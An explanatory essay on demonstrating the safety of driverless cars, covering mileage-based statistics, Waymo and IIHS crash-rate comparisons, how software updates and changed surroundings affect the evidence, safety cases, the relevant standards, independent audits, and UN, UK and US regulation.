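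*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), estimates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. On American roads, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. To demonstrate that rate, driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, because that precision requires observing about 96 deaths. Reported injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to demonstrate that driverless cars match the human injury rate.

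Many engineers want much lower failure rates. Sifakis gives 10⁻⁸ failures per hour as the order of magnitude for safety-critical tasks, and considers it impossible to achieve with current AI components. Demonstrating this rate by testing would take 300 million hours, or 34 years with 1,000 cars driving nonstop. At 25 mph, it equals one failure every 2.5 billion miles, compared with about one death every 92 million miles on American roads.

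Testing can show that a car is unsafe much faster than it can show that a car is safe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a proposed third-party test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The program had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, so an assessor could reject it without millions of miles of testing.

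### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it doesn't support the same conclusion. Their figure applies only if nobody dies and the car stays the same, while Waymo's total combines many versions of its software. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result about deaths alone, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

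| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods it has published in peer-reviewed journals. It takes its crash data from the reports it must send to NHTSA, and puts the data online so that others can repeat the calculation. The figures for human drivers come from police records in the same areas, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

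*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. IIHS reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and events that were not crashes, and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate ranged from 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS found that their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

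Even the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and Waymo's competitors do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate those competitors' crash rates.

The two analyses are good evidence that Waymo's cars hurt fewer people per mile than the average driver in those cities, but it is less clear that the cars are safe enough. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call "safer than a human driver" a superficial measure, partly because total risk can fall while some of it moves from one group of people to another. A crash count can also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, as when the Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses without hitting anyone.

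### What a software update does to the evidence

When Waymo changed its software because of the school buses, its earlier miles became evidence about a previous version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the version of the software that the claim covers, and that reusing data from earlier versions is probably not feasible for learned components. Under this strict standard, a company that updates its cars every few weeks would never collect enough miles to support such a claim.

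*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) offers a calculation that falls between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it. The calculation starts from what the assessor believes before any road test. Suppose the design and verification work make her 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The calculation uses the worst case for the other 10%, which here is a car only just worse than human drivers and therefore hard to tell from an acceptable one.

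The odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1. For 95% confidence they have to reach 19 to 1, so they must rise by a factor of about 2.1. If p is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and ε is a hundredth of it, n miles without a death multiply the odds by

e^((p − ε)n)

This reaches 2.1 at about 69 million miles, a quarter of what Kalra and Paddock require. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles. So verification can save a lot of driving, but only if it justifies the initial confidence.

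Suppose the company updates the software after those 69 million miles. The table shows how many more miles the new version must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse than the old | Further miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

In the last case, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the old miles do not reduce the 20% doubt that the update made the car worse. An assessor who ignores the old record and starts again needs only 69 million miles, but also needs a new reason to be 90% confident in the new version. A proof that still holds after the update, such as one about a simple emergency-braking monitor, can supply part of that reason.

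The surroundings can change too. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies a related method to an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. In its example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer scenarios. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

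Companies can also limit harm while the evidence accumulates by giving an update to a few cars first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method that ties each stage of such a release to how long the assessor can expect the cars to run without failure.

### A safety case for one claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, the warehouse robot's safety case might claim that the robot, at up to 2 m/s, does not drive into anyone standing in an aisle. The part of the case supporting that claim might look like this (the test figures are invented).

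| What has to be true | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold of 1.7 m leaves enough room to stop | proof (requirements check) | some assumption in W may be false |
| The program sends the stop command when it should | proof (implementation check) | the compiler or processor may be faulty |
| The brakes achieve 2 m/s² | 300 test stops, none of them weaker | up to 1% of stops may be weaker, and nobody tested a floor with spilled oil |
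| The scanner detects people | 3,000 trials, nobody missed | it may miss up to 0.1% of people, or more if visitors differ from the volunteers |
| The parts work together | a million simulated journeys without a collision | the simulator contains only what its makers put in |
| Nothing important is missing from W | 10,000 hours of service elsewhere without a collision | there may be up to 3 collisions in 10,000 hours, and the floor and software were different |

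The limits of 1%, 0.1% and 3 in 10,000 hours all come from the formula n ≈ 3/r and are weak on their own. A robot that makes 100 emergency stops a day could have one weak stop every day and still be consistent with the brake tests. The engineers would learn more by recording how hard the robot braked each time. If the weakest of the 300 stops reached 2.8 m/s², there would be some margin.

The proofs make the tests much more efficient. Without them, the engineers could only wait to see whether the robot hits anyone, which might take years. The requirements proof reduces the question of safety to narrower ones, such as how hard the robot brakes, and the engineers can test the brakes 300 times in a day or two. Service in another warehouse can also reveal problems that nobody thought to write down, such as forklift tines above the scanner's beam.

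An assessor should not multiply the small probabilities in the last column as if they were independent, because oil on the floor, for example, would weaken the brakes and could also cause errors in the sensors that count wheel turns. She should also look for missing rows. The claim covers people who stand still, so the safety case needs a separate argument for people who walk towards the robot.

Waymo says it uses a safety case in much this way. It decides whether to release a new version by comparing the results of many kinds of test with criteria set in advance. It later uses the crash statistics to check whether that process works.

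### Which standard covers which fault

Three standards divide up the work for road vehicles:

- ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, including software. If the robot were a car, it would apply to a scanner that stops working and to the programmer's confusion of millimetres with centimetres.
- ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise although nothing has malfunctioned, because a sensor or algorithm has limits or because the specification is inadequate. The raised tines belong here, as does the threshold of 1.5 m. So does most of what went wrong in Uber's software before the crash in Tempe.
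- UL 4600 covers the safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists matters that the argument must address, such as maintenance, updates and the people who support the vehicle, but it does not prescribe a particular technology or set a pass mark for driving. Koopman was its primary author, as he told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023).

A car can comply with ISO 26262 and still be dangerous, because a camera that works exactly as designed may fail to recognise a child. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification for the most critical software but does not require it.

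Aviation has more explicit rules about proofs. Developers of aircraft software usually follow a standard called DO-178C, which relies heavily on reviews and tests. Its 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets them replace some of these with formal proofs. They must justify the assumptions behind each proof and explain why the method never reports that something is true when it may be false. If the proof is about source code, they must also show that the machine code preserves the property, as an automatic tool does for the seL4 kernel. They must still run some tests on the actual computer.

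The aviation rules also apply to tools. If a proof tool replaces other checks and nobody verifies its output, the developer has to qualify the tool by stating what it must do and gathering evidence that it does so. Certificates could reduce this work, because the developer could concentrate on qualifying the small checker instead of the large solver.

None of this tells a regulator how to judge a machine that makes its own decisions. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, found that most existing standards say little or nothing about autonomy. They propose treating an autonomous system as three layers, each with its own kind of evidence:

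- The reactions layer handles fast control, such as steering and braking. Engineers can assess it with the tests and analysis they already use for control systems.
- The rules layer applies explicit rules, such as traffic law. Engineers can write these rules formally and check that the software follows them.
- The principles layer decides what to do when rules conflict or don't fit the situation. Here the assessor has to examine the system's reasons as well as its actions.

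Fisher et al. give the example of a car that exceeds the speed limit, either because it has a wrong belief about the limit or because it has judged that speeding for a moment is the best way to avoid an accident. The car behaves the same way in both cases. Waymo's conflict between waiting for a school bus and getting out of its way would belong to the top layer. The proposal works best for systems built in layers, and a single network that turns camera images into steering commands has no such layers.

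### Who assesses, and who pays?

Engineers who work for the same employer can share a blind spot, just as proof checkers that use the same library can share a fault. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman describes an assessor who works for the company whose product she assesses and may lose her job if she refuses to sign off on it. Her managers face similar pressure, up to the chief executive, whose next round of funding may depend on launching on time. So a company whose system is fairly safe but not safe enough has a strong incentive to risk launching it.

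ISO 26262 addresses part of this problem by requiring that, for the most critical functions, the assessor be independent of the department that did the work, with separate management, resources and release authority. But the assessor may still work for the same company, and the pressure Koopman describes is not limited to one department.

An outside auditor is better placed to refuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which is about companies that develop the most advanced AI models, argues that independent audits can separate judgements about safety from commercial incentives. That is only partly true if the company chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. Having a regulator appoint the auditor and charge the company a fee would weaken this incentive. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) suggests that regulators at least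 find out whether a company's safety case has passed an audit by competent, independent auditors.

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had carried out one such audit, covering its safety-case programme and its remote assistance programme. For the safety case, the auditors studied the policies for making claims, finding evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to see whether they applied these policies. They concluded that the programme followed an industry consortium's guidance and met an international standard for assurance cases, ISO 15026-2. The announcement does not mention any test of the cars or who paid for the audit.

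An audit of this kind can show that a company has a sound procedure and follows it. This matters because a company without one could easily lose track of its own evidence. But a company can follow a good procedure and still accept a false assumption, and an auditor can find that out only by examining the claims and the data behind them.

In the other audit, TÜV SÜD spent several days watching Waymo's remote assistants at work and found that Waymo's policies and practices matched the consortium's guidance. The remote assistant's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin came about two months after the announcement. One mistake does not show that the audit was wrong, because nobody expects the assistants to be perfect. But an assessor needs to know how often they make mistakes, which the announcement does not include.

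### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect them to enter into force in January 2027. Manufacturers will need an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life and evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor the cars in service and record safety data. Their test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

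The rules set few fixed tests. The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them said in March that they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to a session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces. This makes sense for machines whose dangers nobody can list in advance, and no practical driving test could demonstrate a rate of one death in 92 million miles. The assessment therefore depends heavily on the people who read the safety case.

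The United Kingdom and the United States have their own systems.

| | UN rules | UK Automated Vehicles Act | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in late 2026 | adopted, with entry into force expected in January 2027 | passed in 2024, with the full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | long-standing system in force |
| Who decides before cars go on the road | a national approval authority, in countries that use the 1958 agreement | the government authorises the vehicle, and licenses the operator if nobody on board is in charge | manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and some states, such as California, also require permits |
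| How well the car must drive | no unreasonable risk | at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers | federal vehicle standards mostly concern equipment, not driving decisions |
| What happens afterwards | the manufacturer monitors and reports | officials investigate incidents and can suspend or withdraw authorisation | companies report crashes, and NHTSA investigates and can order recalls |

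The draft UN rules also used a human standard, requiring the car to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's and IIHS's comparisons, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo has compared its cars with an attentive, unimpaired driver in simulated conflicts, but says it is hard to calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

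American regulators traditionally step in after something has gone wrong, as NHTSA did with the school buses. The United States voted for the UN rules under a 1998 agreement, but the vote alone does not change this approach. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note from before the vote, explains that under that agreement each country then has to put the rules into effect through its own regulatory process.

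The other group of countries adopted the same rules under an agreement of 1958, which includes mutual recognition. Once one of them approves a car, its manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks. This spares assessors in dozens of countries from repeating the same work, but it gives manufacturers a reason to apply to the most lenient authority. Assessors elsewhere may then have to accept a car whose safety case they would have rejected.
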